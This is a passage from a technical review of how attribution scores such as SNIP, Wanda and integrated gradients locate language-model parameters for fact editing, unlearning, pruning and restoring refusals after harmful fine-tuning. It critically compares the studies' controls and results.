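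Choosing neurons by score helped more when prompts used another name for the subject, by 15.9 points on LLaMA-2 and 10.6 on LLaMA-3. On GPT-J, an older model, it also raised the basic success rate from 85.6% to 99.8%. The scores are therefore useful for editing.

Some of that information may only be about which layers to use, because FiNE's neurons are mostly in higher layers and the random neurons used as a control were apparently not drawn from the same layers. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, editing its top-scoring neurons led to right answers with other names 73.7% of the time, no better than editing random neurons. In layers 15, 20 and 25, the rate was between 85.8% and 87.3%. Random neurons from those layers would be a better control.

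FiNE uses a different score from integrated gradients, SNIP and Wanda. Pan and colleagues also tested edits to knowledge neurons, which integrated gradients selects, but after those edits LLaMA-2 gave the new answer less often than before. The fixed formula for changing the neurons may explain this result as much as their location does.

In *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) likewise fine-tuned only the neurons that contributed most to a fact. Their edits generalised better and were more specific than those of earlier fine-tuning methods. The researchers also added training data to protect other facts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the right neurons.

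### Choosing a layer with Weight-Adjusted Gradients

Datta and colleagues ran the closest thing to a test of SNIP. The absolute values of their Weight-Adjusted Gradients are SNIP scores. They scored weights on a small set of facts and chose the MLP layer with the highest concentration of large absolute scores. They then edited new facts at that layer with R-ROME, a revised version of ROME, and compared the results with those from editing a layer chosen by causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes causal tracing.

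Across two models and four datasets, the gradient scores improved the overall editing score by an average of 3.38%. The gain came entirely from Gemma3-12B, whose score on one dataset, for example, rose from 0.751 to 0.810. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the score rose by less than 0.003 on two datasets, did not change on the third, and fell from 0.814 to 0.803 on the fourth.

Datta and colleagues did not test random layers, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a random layer might have achieved some of the improvement that gradient scores showed over causal mediation analysis. In Pan and colleagues' tests, removing ROME's localisation step preserved about 14 points more of the other facts about a subject on both LLaMA models, but slightly lowered edit success. The largest gains from gradient scores were also in preserving unrelated facts, and in applying the edited fact to related questions.

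These results don't conflict with those of Hase and colleagues, because Datta and colleagues chose one layer for a whole set of facts rather than a separate layer for each fact. They are modest evidence that a SNIP-like score can find a good default layer in some models. Researchers can also find one by trying edits at different layers on a small sample of facts, as Park and Jo did.

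## Does unlearning work better when confined to the located parameters?

An edit can succeed by outweighing the old answer, but unlearning has a stricter aim. Ideally, it would produce the model that training would have produced without the data to be forgotten. Retraining a large language model to get there costs too much, so researchers fine-tune the existing one to minimise

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

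The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model loses the unwanted information (the forget set). The retain loss $\ell_r$ is the ordinary loss on examples of what the model should keep (the retain set), and $\lambda$ balances the two losses.

Fine-tuning all the weights this way often damages other abilities. If the unwanted information occupies a small part of the model, changing only that part should remove it and spare the rest. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) defines localised unlearning as identifying and modifying only a subset of the parameters for a given forget set. This definition doesn't require the subset to store the information. Changing fewer parameters might itself limit the damage, so a fair test needs to compare the located subset with a random one of the same size.

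### How WAGLE and MemFlex choose

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score each weight by

$$S_i=\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\ell_f}{\partial\theta_i}-\frac1\gamma\,\frac{\partial\ell_r}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial\ell_f}{\partial\theta_i}$$

and update only the weights with the largest absolute scores. The first term is the signed SNIP product for the forget loss. The second is meant to account for the retain set, and $\gamma$ is a rough estimate of the retain loss's curvature.

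The score is derived as an estimate of how much the forget loss would change if one rescaled a weight slightly and then retrained the model to minimise the retain loss. Computed exactly, this change would be zero for every weight, because retraining could undo the rescaling. The formula gives non-zero values only because the derivation approximates the retraining step, so the score has to be justified by experiments.

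The value of $\gamma$ determines which term dominates. For TOFU, a standard set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$, so the second term outweighs the first unless a weight's retain gradient is less than a millionth of the weight. Since WAGLE ignores the sign of the total, it can select weights that strongly affect both losses.

The table shows their results on TOFU with LLaMA2-7B-chat. Forgetting and utility are averages of several measures, and higher is better for both. NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the model to give the unwanted answers less probability than the original model did. PO (preference optimisation) trains it to decline to answer.

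| Weights updated | Forgetting, NPO | Utility, NPO | Forgetting, PO | Utility, PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.245 | 0.904 | 0.245 | 0.904 |
| All | 0.958 | 0.562 | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Random selection | 0.955 | 0.423 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| Highest Wanda scores | 0.329 | 0.863 | 0.663 | 0.706 |
| WAGLE | 0.960 | 0.619 | 0.742 | 0.894 |

Wanda did badly. With its selection, the model forgot little under NPO, and under PO it forgot less and lost more utility than with a random selection. WAGLE beat the random selection on all four measures, by a wide margin for utility under NPO. But NPO had run for so long that even updating all the weights cut accuracy on the retain set from 0.86 to 0.53, so stopping earlier might have changed the comparison. WAGLE also hardly localises anything. It worked best when it selected 80% to 95% of the weights, so its main effect is to freeze the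 rest.

For two other tasks, Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^4$ or more, which makes the second term negligible and leaves a score very close to SNIP. When they used WAGLE to unlearn the Harry Potter books, the model's overlap with the original text fell to 0.043, compared with 0.074 when they updated all the weights and 0.063 when they used Wanda to select them. WAGLE also reduced toxic output more than either alternative. These are the most direct results for a SNIP-like score in unlearning, but neither comparison included a random selection of weights.

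MemFlex (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024, *To Forget or Not?*) selects whole modules instead of single weights. It replaces the answers to the forget questions with random ones, computes the gradient, and averages it over five repetitions. It does the same for the retain questions, then selects the modules where the forget gradient is large and points in a different direction from the retain gradient. The direction requirement is weak, since it excludes only modules where the two gradients have a cosine similarity above roughly 0.92 to 0.96.

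In one of Tian and colleagues' tests, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had to forget fictitious authors' private details, such as addresses, and keep public ones, such as awards. With MemFlex, the model forgot 83% of the private details and kept 82% of the public ones. With the best method that didn't use localisation, it forgot 90% and kept 66%. Tian and colleagues attribute MemFlex's result to precise localisation, but they didn't test random modules, and they trained MemFlex at six times the learning rate of the other methods.

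### Random value vectors

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, added the missing control. They also objected to comparing methods at a single point in training, since a method can look better just because the model has forgotten less.

The experiments measured memory by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete correctly after seeing the beginning. If the model needs the first four tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, the extraction strength is 0.6. Each model was trained until it had forgotten nearly everything, and its weights were then blended with the original weights in steps of 5%. Each blend gives one point on a curve of retention against forgetting, and the area under the curve summarises the trade-off. A second measure is TOFU's forget quality, which measures how closely the model resembles one that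 never learned the facts. It is taken at the point where the model has lost 5% of its general utility, and values closer to 0 are better.

They adapted three methods to score value vectors, updated the highest-scoring 10% with NPO, and compared the results with those from updating random selections of 10%. "Activations" is the same score as in the injection test.

| Selection | Area, LLaMA3.1-8B | Forget quality, LLaMA3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality, OLMo2-7B |
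|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection ranked first in every column. On LLaMA3.1-8B, its lead over WAGLE in area was no larger than the variation between random draws (0.005), but on OLMo2-7B all three methods were clearly worse than random selection.

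The scores may still have found influential vectors. Lee and colleagues needed a learning rate of $6\times10^{-5}$ to reach nearly complete forgetting with the random vectors, but only $10^{-5}$ with those that Activations and WAGLE selected. Small changes to the selected vectors apparently had large effects on the retained facts as well as the forgotten ones.

Scoring whole value vectors could put WAGLE at a disadvantage, because its positive and negative scores can cancel when averaged over a vector. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test on LLaMA3.1-8B with WAGLE's original design, updating 80% of the individual weights. The random selection was again slightly ahead in area (0.536 against 0.532) and further ahead in forget quality (−11.40 against −13.54). When they updated only 5% of the value vectors, or used a different unlearning objective, WAGLE was 0.005 better in area but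 worse in forget quality. None of the random selections was layer-matched, so the scores may have ranked vectors well within each layer but done badly because they favoured the wrong layers.

### The true location

Poor results from three methods could simply mean that they picked the wrong parameters. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues planted the facts themselves:

1. They trained a model on the retain set, updating all its weights. This model has never seen the forget set, so it is the ideal outcome of unlearning.
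2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. They then unlearned the forget set by updating either the planted vectors or an equally large random set that excluded them.

The experiments used two models, four unlearning objectives and five random seeds. The objectives were NPO; a weighted form of gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set; a method that trains the model to prefer "I don't know"; and one that pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random direction.

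Updating the true location brought no detectable benefit. It did better than the random location in nine of 16 comparisons (two measures for each combination of model and objective), and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values don't prove that the two locations work equally well, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007, so any advantage on that measure is probably too small to matter. The estimates of forget quality were noisier. On a separate dataset of synthetic personal records, the areas were 0.482 for the true location and 0.473 for the random one (p = 0.44).

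This result is surprising because the model before unlearning differs from the ideal one only in the planted vectors, so restoring their old values would undo the planting exactly. But the four objectives are based on what the model produces or represents, and many changes to the weights satisfy them. Lee and colleagues also tried a more direct objective, which trains each MLP layer's output to match that of the ideal model. Updating random vectors met this objective about as well as updating the planted ones.

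This experiment stored the knowledge in one region by design, which conflicts with Lee and colleagues' suggestion that localised unlearning may fail because no single region is responsible for the knowledge. The results support a different explanation, that a model can stop giving an answer through changes almost anywhere. When the random vectors changed, the planted ones did not, so the model must have overridden the stored information instead of erasing it. If a planted vector adds 3 to the score for "Dublin", unlearning can reset that vector or train another one to subtract 3. Both produce the same answers, but later fine-tuning that disturbs the second vector could bring "Dublin" back. Lee and colleagues did not test for this.

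### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues did test for it, and for whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the information. They planted details of 1,200 synthetic people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in two models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in the attention and MLP matrices of all but the last two layers. With 1% or 2% per group, the models failed to memorise enough. Text about a group could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set, so each set occupied 15% of the weights available for planting.

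To measure localisation, they scored each weight by how unlearning had changed it, for example by the size of the change or whether it reversed the change made during planting. They computed the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for separating the forget set's weights from the rest using several such scores, and reported the best result.

The study tested three existing methods, SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, can update any weight. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, edits a few early-to-middle MLP layers. A fourth method, OracleGrad, was built for comparison. It is given the true location and changes only the parameters there, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

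The table gives the results for email addresses. "Recalled" is the percentage of an answer's tokens that the model still ranks first. "Retain probability" is the probability (in per cent) that the model gives to the right answers it should keep, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Method | AUC | Forget set recalled | Retain set recalled | Retain probability | Change in MMLU, points |
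|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 | 100 | −1.8 |
| 1B | OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 | 99.9 | −1.2 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100 | 100 | −28.8 |
| 7B | OracleGrad | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100 | 99.9 | −1.5 |

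None of the three existing methods did noticeably better than chance at changing the right weights. SimNPO's AUC on the 1B model rose slightly, to 0.519, when the retain set's weights also counted as right, so its small advantage over chance was not specific to the forget set. OracleGrad's AUC is high by design, so it isn't evidence of success. It may fall short of 1 because some weights in the permitted set didn't change. If 83% of the permitted weights changed, the AUC based on the size of the changes would be 0.915.

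The AUC is a harsh test for AlphaEdit and MemFlex because the planted weights are spread evenly through the matrices. Every module contains about the same share of them, so the choice of modules can't raise the AUC above 0.5. Only differences in how much the weights change within a module can raise it. Boglioni and colleagues also checked the AUC within the edited modules and found it no better. They could have planted the details in whole attention heads and neurons instead, which worked equally well in their preliminary tests and would have given MemFlex something to find.

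To see whether the information could return, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then tried 200 prompts for each person in the forget set. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO fewer, and OracleGrad the fewest. But SimNPO resisted recovery of phone numbers and driver's licences as well as OracleGrad did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. OracleGrad didn't always forget best either. The 1B model still recalled 6.3% of the phone-number tokens after OracleGrad, compared with 1.7% after SimNPO.

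### What OracleGrad's success leaves open

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in three ways that could each explain its success. It changes the right weights, it can change only 15% of the weights open to planting, and it uses a different objective. Boglioni and colleagues didn't test OracleGrad's objective on a random 15% of the weights. When Lee and colleagues used this control, the apparent benefit of the true location disappeared.

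The two studies therefore don't contradict each other:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to forget planted in | 10% of value vectors | 15% of eligible weights, in attention and MLP layers |
| Facts to keep stored in | Any of the weights | A separate 15% of those weights |
| Outcomes | Forgetting and retention | The same, plus which weights changed and whether facts returned |
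| Random location of equal size | Yes | No |

The second row gives OracleGrad an advantage that no method would have in an ordinary model, because its updates can't touch the weights that hold the details it should keep. A fair random control would also have to avoid those weights, or it would damage retention for a reason unrelated to finding the forget set. The remaining 70% of the eligible weights are more than enough to draw a random 15% from. Running the relearning attack on a model unlearned with OracleGrad would show whether confining updates to the true location makes forgetting more durable. The example of the vector that subtracts 3 gives a reason to expect that it does.

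The type of unit being located may also matter. One value vector can easily cancel another, as in that example, but a change scattered over attention and MLP weights may be harder to cancel. If so, knowing the true location would help more in LACUNA than in the experiments on value vectors.

### Studies that report gains

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared unlearning at several locations, including random ones, and tested relearning. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one task was to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. They argue that methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching tend to select the late components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer, and that unlearning should instead change the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up.

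To find those layers, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLPs in the layers where accuracy rose fastest, roughly layers 2 to 8. For more varied facts, they used patching to find the MLPs that supply the late components. Attribution patching selected very different parameters. In one experiment, it selected 60% of the parameters in the late MLPs but only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs.

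The table shows the accuracy that remained after unlearning the facts about the basketball players. The multiple-choice test covers the same facts in a format that the unlearning didn't use.

| Parameters updated | Original format | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
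| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

Attribution patching is the closest of these methods to integrated gradients. Unlearning confined to the components it located removed the facts in the original format but left most of them available in another. Updating only the lookup MLPs worked much better, and somewhat better than updating the whole model. The random components are a poor control here, because updating them didn't remove the facts even in the original format. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended heavily on the location, but they tuned it only for causal tracing, the lookup MLPs and the whole model. For the random components, they used the rate chosen for causal tracing.

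Random MLPs, which used the same learning rate as the lookup MLPs, are a better control. In the experiments that replaced facts with false ones, editing the lookup MLPs was more robust to multiple-choice questions than editing random MLPs or any other selection. This is the best evidence that location can help, but it concerns layers chosen by studying how the model retrieves facts, not weights or neurons selected by an attribution score.

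The evidence on relearning is weaker. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on half of the replaced facts about athletes, accuracy on the other half recovered to as much as 63% after causal-tracing edits, but only to about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. But editing random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was "competitive" with editing the lookup MLPs, so the results mainly show that causal tracing was a poor way to choose where to edit. The classifiers also detected the original sport in early layers after causal-tracing edits, and much less after lookup edits, partly because changing a late layer can't alter the activations of an earlier one.

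*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues, 2025) presents Deletion by Example Localization (DEL), which finds the parameters critical for a set of examples and then fine-tunes only those, using only the data to be kept. The researchers report that DEL balanced unlearning and test accuracy better than earlier methods, and that its way of choosing parameters also worked well with other unlearning algorithms. However, beating other ways of choosing parameters is a weaker result than it sounds, because three such methods did no better than chance on language models.

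*Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that unlearning after ordinary training is fundamentally limited, because the components that memorise text also serve general abilities. If so, even a perfect score couldn't identify a set of parameters to change without harming those abilities. The planting experiments can't test this, since they put the information in a separate place from the start. Boglioni and colleagues suggest doing the same when training on sensitive data, so that its location is known before anyone asks to remove it.

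## Can a score separate one behaviour from general ability?

A weight can score high on refusals because it helps the model refuse, or because the model needs it to understand the request or write English. A ranking computed on refusals alone will therefore put many generally useful weights near the top. The same problem affects scores for reasoning or any other broad ability.

### Two rankings or one contrast

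One remedy is to compute the same score on two datasets, one that shows the behaviour and one of ordinary text, and then select the weights that rank near the top on the behaviour dataset but not on the ordinary text.

Another is to build the comparison into the score, using pairs of prompts that match in topic and wording but differ in whether they call for the behaviour. Units that only process the topic should score about the same on both prompts, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. A further penalty can exclude units that matter to general text:

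$$C_i=r_i^{\text{behaviour}}-r_i^{\text{matched}}-\lambda\,r_i^{\text{text}}$$

Each $r_i$ is the unit's rank on one kind of text, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda=0.5$, a unit with ranks of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.4. A unit that ranks at 0.95 on all three gets −0.475, although it matters more to the behaviour than the first unit does.

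Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for weights specific to mathematics. They ranked weights by Wanda score, once on maths problems and once on tests of reading or general knowledge, took the top few per cent of each layer in both rankings, and kept the weights that appeared only in the maths list. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, zeroing the whole maths list destroyed performance on both the maths problems and the other tests. Zeroing only the maths-specific weights still destroyed maths performance, but hurt the other tests about as much as zeroing the same number of random weights.

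This is good evidence that the second ranking helps. The specific weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers, so a layer-matched control would probably have given similar results. A control matched for weight size would have been stricter, because Wanda scores increase with weight size.

Christ and colleagues also multiplied the specific weights by 1.1 (1.01 in the largest model), which raised scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 4–17%. This result is weaker because they tested on only 200 problems, reported the best of several selection sizes, and found that enlarging random weights sometimes helped too.

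Comparing two lists can discard weights that score much higher on maths than on other text. This is easy to see with Wanda, whose scores depend on the dataset only through the input norms. Suppose an input has a norm of 2 on maths and 1 on other text, and a weight needs a score of at least 1 to enter either list. Weights on this input count as "maths-specific" if their size is between 0.5 and 1. A weight of size 1.5 scores 3 on maths and 1.5 on other text, so the method discards it for being in both lists, even though its score also doubles on maths. The method therefore selects weights of intermediate size on inputs that are more active on maths, and many of them may be close to one of the two cut-offs.

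A different sample of text could easily move such borderline weights in or out of the selection. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, measured this effect for safety. They selected "safety regions" with ten different datasets of harmful requests and divided the number of weights in all ten regions by the number in at least one. They repeated the calculation after removing the weights that scored high on ordinary requests. The ranges cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs.

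| Score | Overlap of ten regions | After subtracting generally useful weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

(NLSR is a method of restoring safety with its own score.)

The overlap of ten sets can be low even when most of each set is shared. If 80% of each region were common to all ten datasets and the other 20% were unique to each, the overlap would be 0.8/2.8, or 0.29. SNIP's figures are therefore compatible with a large shared region. Wanda's higher overlap isn't evidence that it is better at finding the safety region, because its score depends partly on the sizes of the weights, which are the same for every dataset.

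The drop after subtraction is more worrying, because the remaining weights are supposed to be specific to safety. Nine of the ten datasets also came from a single source, which probably made the regions more alike. When each dataset covered only one kind of harm, SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more for datasets with similar content (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77), so the scores seem to respond partly to a request's topic. Li, Su and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency and do not deny that the methods can work in particular settings.

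### Restoring safety with SNIP and Wanda

Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that safety behaviour depended on a small share of a model's parameters. If so, developers might be able to protect those parameters during fine-tuning or restore them afterwards. Li, Su and colleagues cite two studies in which freezing the located parameters preserved safety during fine-tuning, and one in which it did not.

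Restoration has had more success. A few harmful examples in a customer's fine-tuning data can make a safety-trained model much less likely to refuse. NLSR, the method of Yi and colleagues, repairs such a model without further training:

1. Build a safer reference model by exaggerating the effect of safety training. If $W_0$ holds the added weights before the last stage of that training and $W_a$ holds them afterwards, the reference uses $W_a+0.9\,(W_a-W_0)$.
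2. Score the reference model's weights on refusals and select the top 20%.
3. Find the layers where fine-tuning has changed the selected weights most, and copy the reference values into those layers.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, with 5% harmful examples in the data. For its own score, NLSR simplifies each matrix in a way that best preserves the matrix's output on refusals, then ranks the weights by size.

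| Weights restored | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 94.8 |
| Random | 46.1 | 95.8 |
| Wanda | 31.4 | 95.8 |
| SNIP | 30.1 | 96.0 |
| NLSR's own score | 20.4 | 96.2 |

Choosing which weights to copy by SNIP or Wanda score clearly worked better than choosing them at random, although choosing them at random gave about 40% as much improvement. Yi and colleagues attribute the random result to the safety-related weights that a random selection includes. Another possibility is that safety training made small changes to a great many weights, so that copying any large share of them helps.

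Much of the improvement also depends on the exaggerated reference model. After fine-tuning on news classification, for example, 29.9% of answers were still harmful after restoration with the exaggeration, compared with 44.4% without it. The experiment provides little evidence on whether safety can be separated from general ability, because even random restoration did not reduce accuracy on this easy task.

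*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) also repairs models after harmful fine-tuning, but removes weights instead of restoring them. It computes Wanda scores on harmful requests with harmful answers, and sets the 20% of weights with the highest scores to zero. On the same sentiment task, with Llama2-7B, this reduced harmful answers from 73.5% to 60.9% on average and accuracy from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, harmful answers did not fall (52.3% before, 52.9% after).

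That the model still worked is surprising, because Christ and colleagues found that zeroing the top Wanda weights destroyed all of a model's abilities. A plausible explanation is that Huang and colleagues zeroed weights only in the LoRA adapter that fine-tuning had trained. The original model would then be intact, and removing the adapter's strongest weights would partly undo the fine-tuning, whether or not those weights were specific to harmful answers. Huang and colleagues mainly compare their method with other defences, which doesn't show how much the Wanda ranking contributes.

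Pruning can weaken refusals too, because it keeps the weights that score high on ordinary text. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li and colleagues restore some of the pruned weights in models that handle both images and text. They first find the attention heads that matter most to the model's response to harmful requests. Within those heads, they restore pruned weights that score high on refusals and just below the cutoff on ordinary requests. They use this second ranking to keep weights that are useful for both purposes, whereas Christ and colleagues used theirs to exclude them.

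Pruning half the weights of Qwen2.5-VL with SNIP raised the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely from 1.9% to 6.4%. Restoring some of the pruned weights reduced this to 4.2%. After Wanda pruning, restoring only about two in every million pruned weights reduced the rate from 14.5% to 11.0%. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed in either case.

Across six models pruned with Wanda, restoration recovered between 15% and 104% of the lost safety. Both ends of that range are uncertain. The 15% amounts to seven fewer unsafe answers out of 968. The 104% comes from the best of several settings, which the researchers compared on the same test prompts. Other settings recovered as little as 36% in that model.

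Li and colleagues also tried restoring whole heads. In Qwen2.5-VL, this restored 650 times as many weights as restoring only the highest-scoring ones, and left two more unsafe answers out of 500. A few weights therefore seem to be enough for most of the benefit, but the comparison can't show that they have to be the highest-scoring ones. Testing that would require restoring an equally small random set of pruned weights from the same heads.

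### Adding refusals by removing weight rows

A contrastive score gave the best evidence so far that attribution can identify parameters relevant to one behaviour. After their language-modelling experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for weight rows whose removal would make a model refuse more harmful requests. They scored each row by how much it favoured complying over refusing at the start of the answer, compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty for rows that matter to general text. The calibration set had 64 prompt pairs for each of five categories of harm.

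They tested the edited models on 500 other harmful prompts per category. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, in per cent, with rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and by integrated gradients (IG). "Maths" is accuracy on GSM8K after editing; the original model scored 51.0%. The layer-matched random rows are a control for LRP only.

| Category | Refused, LRP | Refused, random rows | Maths, LRP | Refused, IG | Maths, IG |
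|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 84.4 | 23.6 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 | 18.8 | 83.8 | 17.1 |
| Adult content | 49.8 | 4.3 | 22.7 | 54.4 | 5.9 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 17.9 |
| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 54.0 | 6.1 |

Before the edits, the model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts and 2.4% of the legal ones. Editing rows chosen by their average activation did not add refusals in any category. Eswar and colleagues did not test SNIP or Wanda here.

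The layer-matched control shows that LRP did more than find the right layers, but it exaggerates LRP's advantage for medical and legal prompts. For those categories LRP removed 10% of all rows, and removing a random 10% probably ruins the model, so that it can neither comply nor refuse. Removing LRP's rows avoids some of this damage because the score penalises rows that are important to general text. A fairer control would draw random rows with equally low importance to general text. Eswar and colleagues also ran a random selection with the number of rows tuned to give the most refusals without too much damage. Its refusal rates were 12.0% on medical prompts and 6.6% on legal ones, still far below LRP's.

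The edits were less specific than the refusal rates suggest. For hate and crime, the edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. But on other harmless prompts that merely look harmful, refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%, depending on the category and method. The edits seem to have made the model more likely to refuse anything that resembles a harmful request.

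The edits also damaged reasoning considerably. Even in the hate and crime categories, the model lost 22 to 34 points on GSM8K, while perplexity rose by only two to four. After the medical and legal edits with LRP, the model solved none of the maths problems and lost about 45 points on MMLU. For those two categories, integrated gradients needed only 1% of the rows and lowered MMLU by much less, 9 and 19 points.

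LRP and integrated gradients achieved all this with largely different rows. Across four models, the rows in both methods' top 1% made up only 3–6% of all the rows that either method selected, or about 6–11% of each method's own selection. This overlap is well above chance, but it rules out any claim that the selected rows are the only ones that work. Eswar and colleagues claim that removing the rows is sufficient to add refusals and that the effect depends on which rows are removed, but not that these rows are necessary.

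The rows are also unlikely to store the model's tendency to refuse, because removing a row can add refusals only if the row held something that reduced them.

Refusal may not be a single behaviour at this level. In Qwen3-8B, the LRP rows for hate and crime prompts had an overlap of 0.445, and those for medical and legal prompts had an overlap of 0.287, but the overlap between the two groups was at most 0.13. A score computed on one kind of harmful request may therefore miss many of the parameters that matter for refusing another.

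### Reasoning tokens and answer tokens

A reasoning model writes out its working before giving an answer, so researchers measuring which parts of the model matter for reasoning must also choose whether to score them by their effect on the working or on the answer. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested how much this choice matters in four Qwen-based models, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. One model of each size had learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, and the other was an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

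Mishra mean-ablated each attention head and scored it by the rise in loss, separately on the answer tokens and the reasoning tokens. The calibration set contained 128 GSM8K problems that the model had solved. Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads, about one in eight in the smaller models, and tested the pruned models on at least 500 other problems. The number of heads removed was roughly enough to halve the original accuracy when pruning by the reasoning-token score.

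| Model | Calibration samples drawn | Accuracy lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, trained to reason | 5 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| 1.5B, ordinary | 5 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| 7B, trained to reason | 3 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| 7B, ordinary | 3 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The harm is clear in the small models. The 7B results are unresolved, as Mishra says, because they varied so much between calibration samples. In the 7B model trained to reason, the three differences were −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points.

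Mishra attributes the problem to saturation. The model's working usually states the answer before the final answer does, so the model only has to copy it and the loss on the answer tokens is almost zero (at most 0.004). In the two models trained to reason, a single head accounted for at least 97% of the total importance, which left the ranking of the other heads nearly arbitrary.

But one of Mishra's controls suggests that saturation isn't the whole explanation. Removing the working from the prompt raised the loss on the answer tokens to well over 1, so the target was no longer saturated. Pruning by scores on those answer tokens was still 27.6 and 35.9 points worse in the small models than pruning by scores on reasoning tokens. A simpler explanation that would cover both results is that the model has to produce the working to solve a new problem, and only the scores on reasoning tokens measure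 what that requires.

The loss did not always show the damage. In both 7B models, pruning by answer tokens gave a slightly lower loss on the reasoning tokens than pruning by reasoning tokens, even though the ordinary model then solved fewer problems. This result and the lost maths ability in the refusal experiment are good reasons not to rely on perplexity to check whether an edit has preserved general ability.

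### Single neurons and groups

To test how small a part of a model one can score reliably, Mishra also removed MLP neurons, singly or in groups, from the 1.5B model trained to reason. Mishra ranked the effects of these removals separately on each half of the calibration set. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.059 for single neurons, so their rankings were almost pure noise, but it was 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100.

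The effects of removing single neurons also did not add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing a group of 100 neurons increased the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the effects of removing the same neurons one at a time summed to a decrease in all 50. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out.

Measurement error could also explain the disagreement. The typical effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone could produce. Random errors would make about half of the sums negative, but all fifty were negative. This suggests a small, consistent bias in the measurements, which would grow when a hundred of them are added together. The experiment shows that these single-neuron effects are too small to rank, but it is weaker evidence about how neurons combine.

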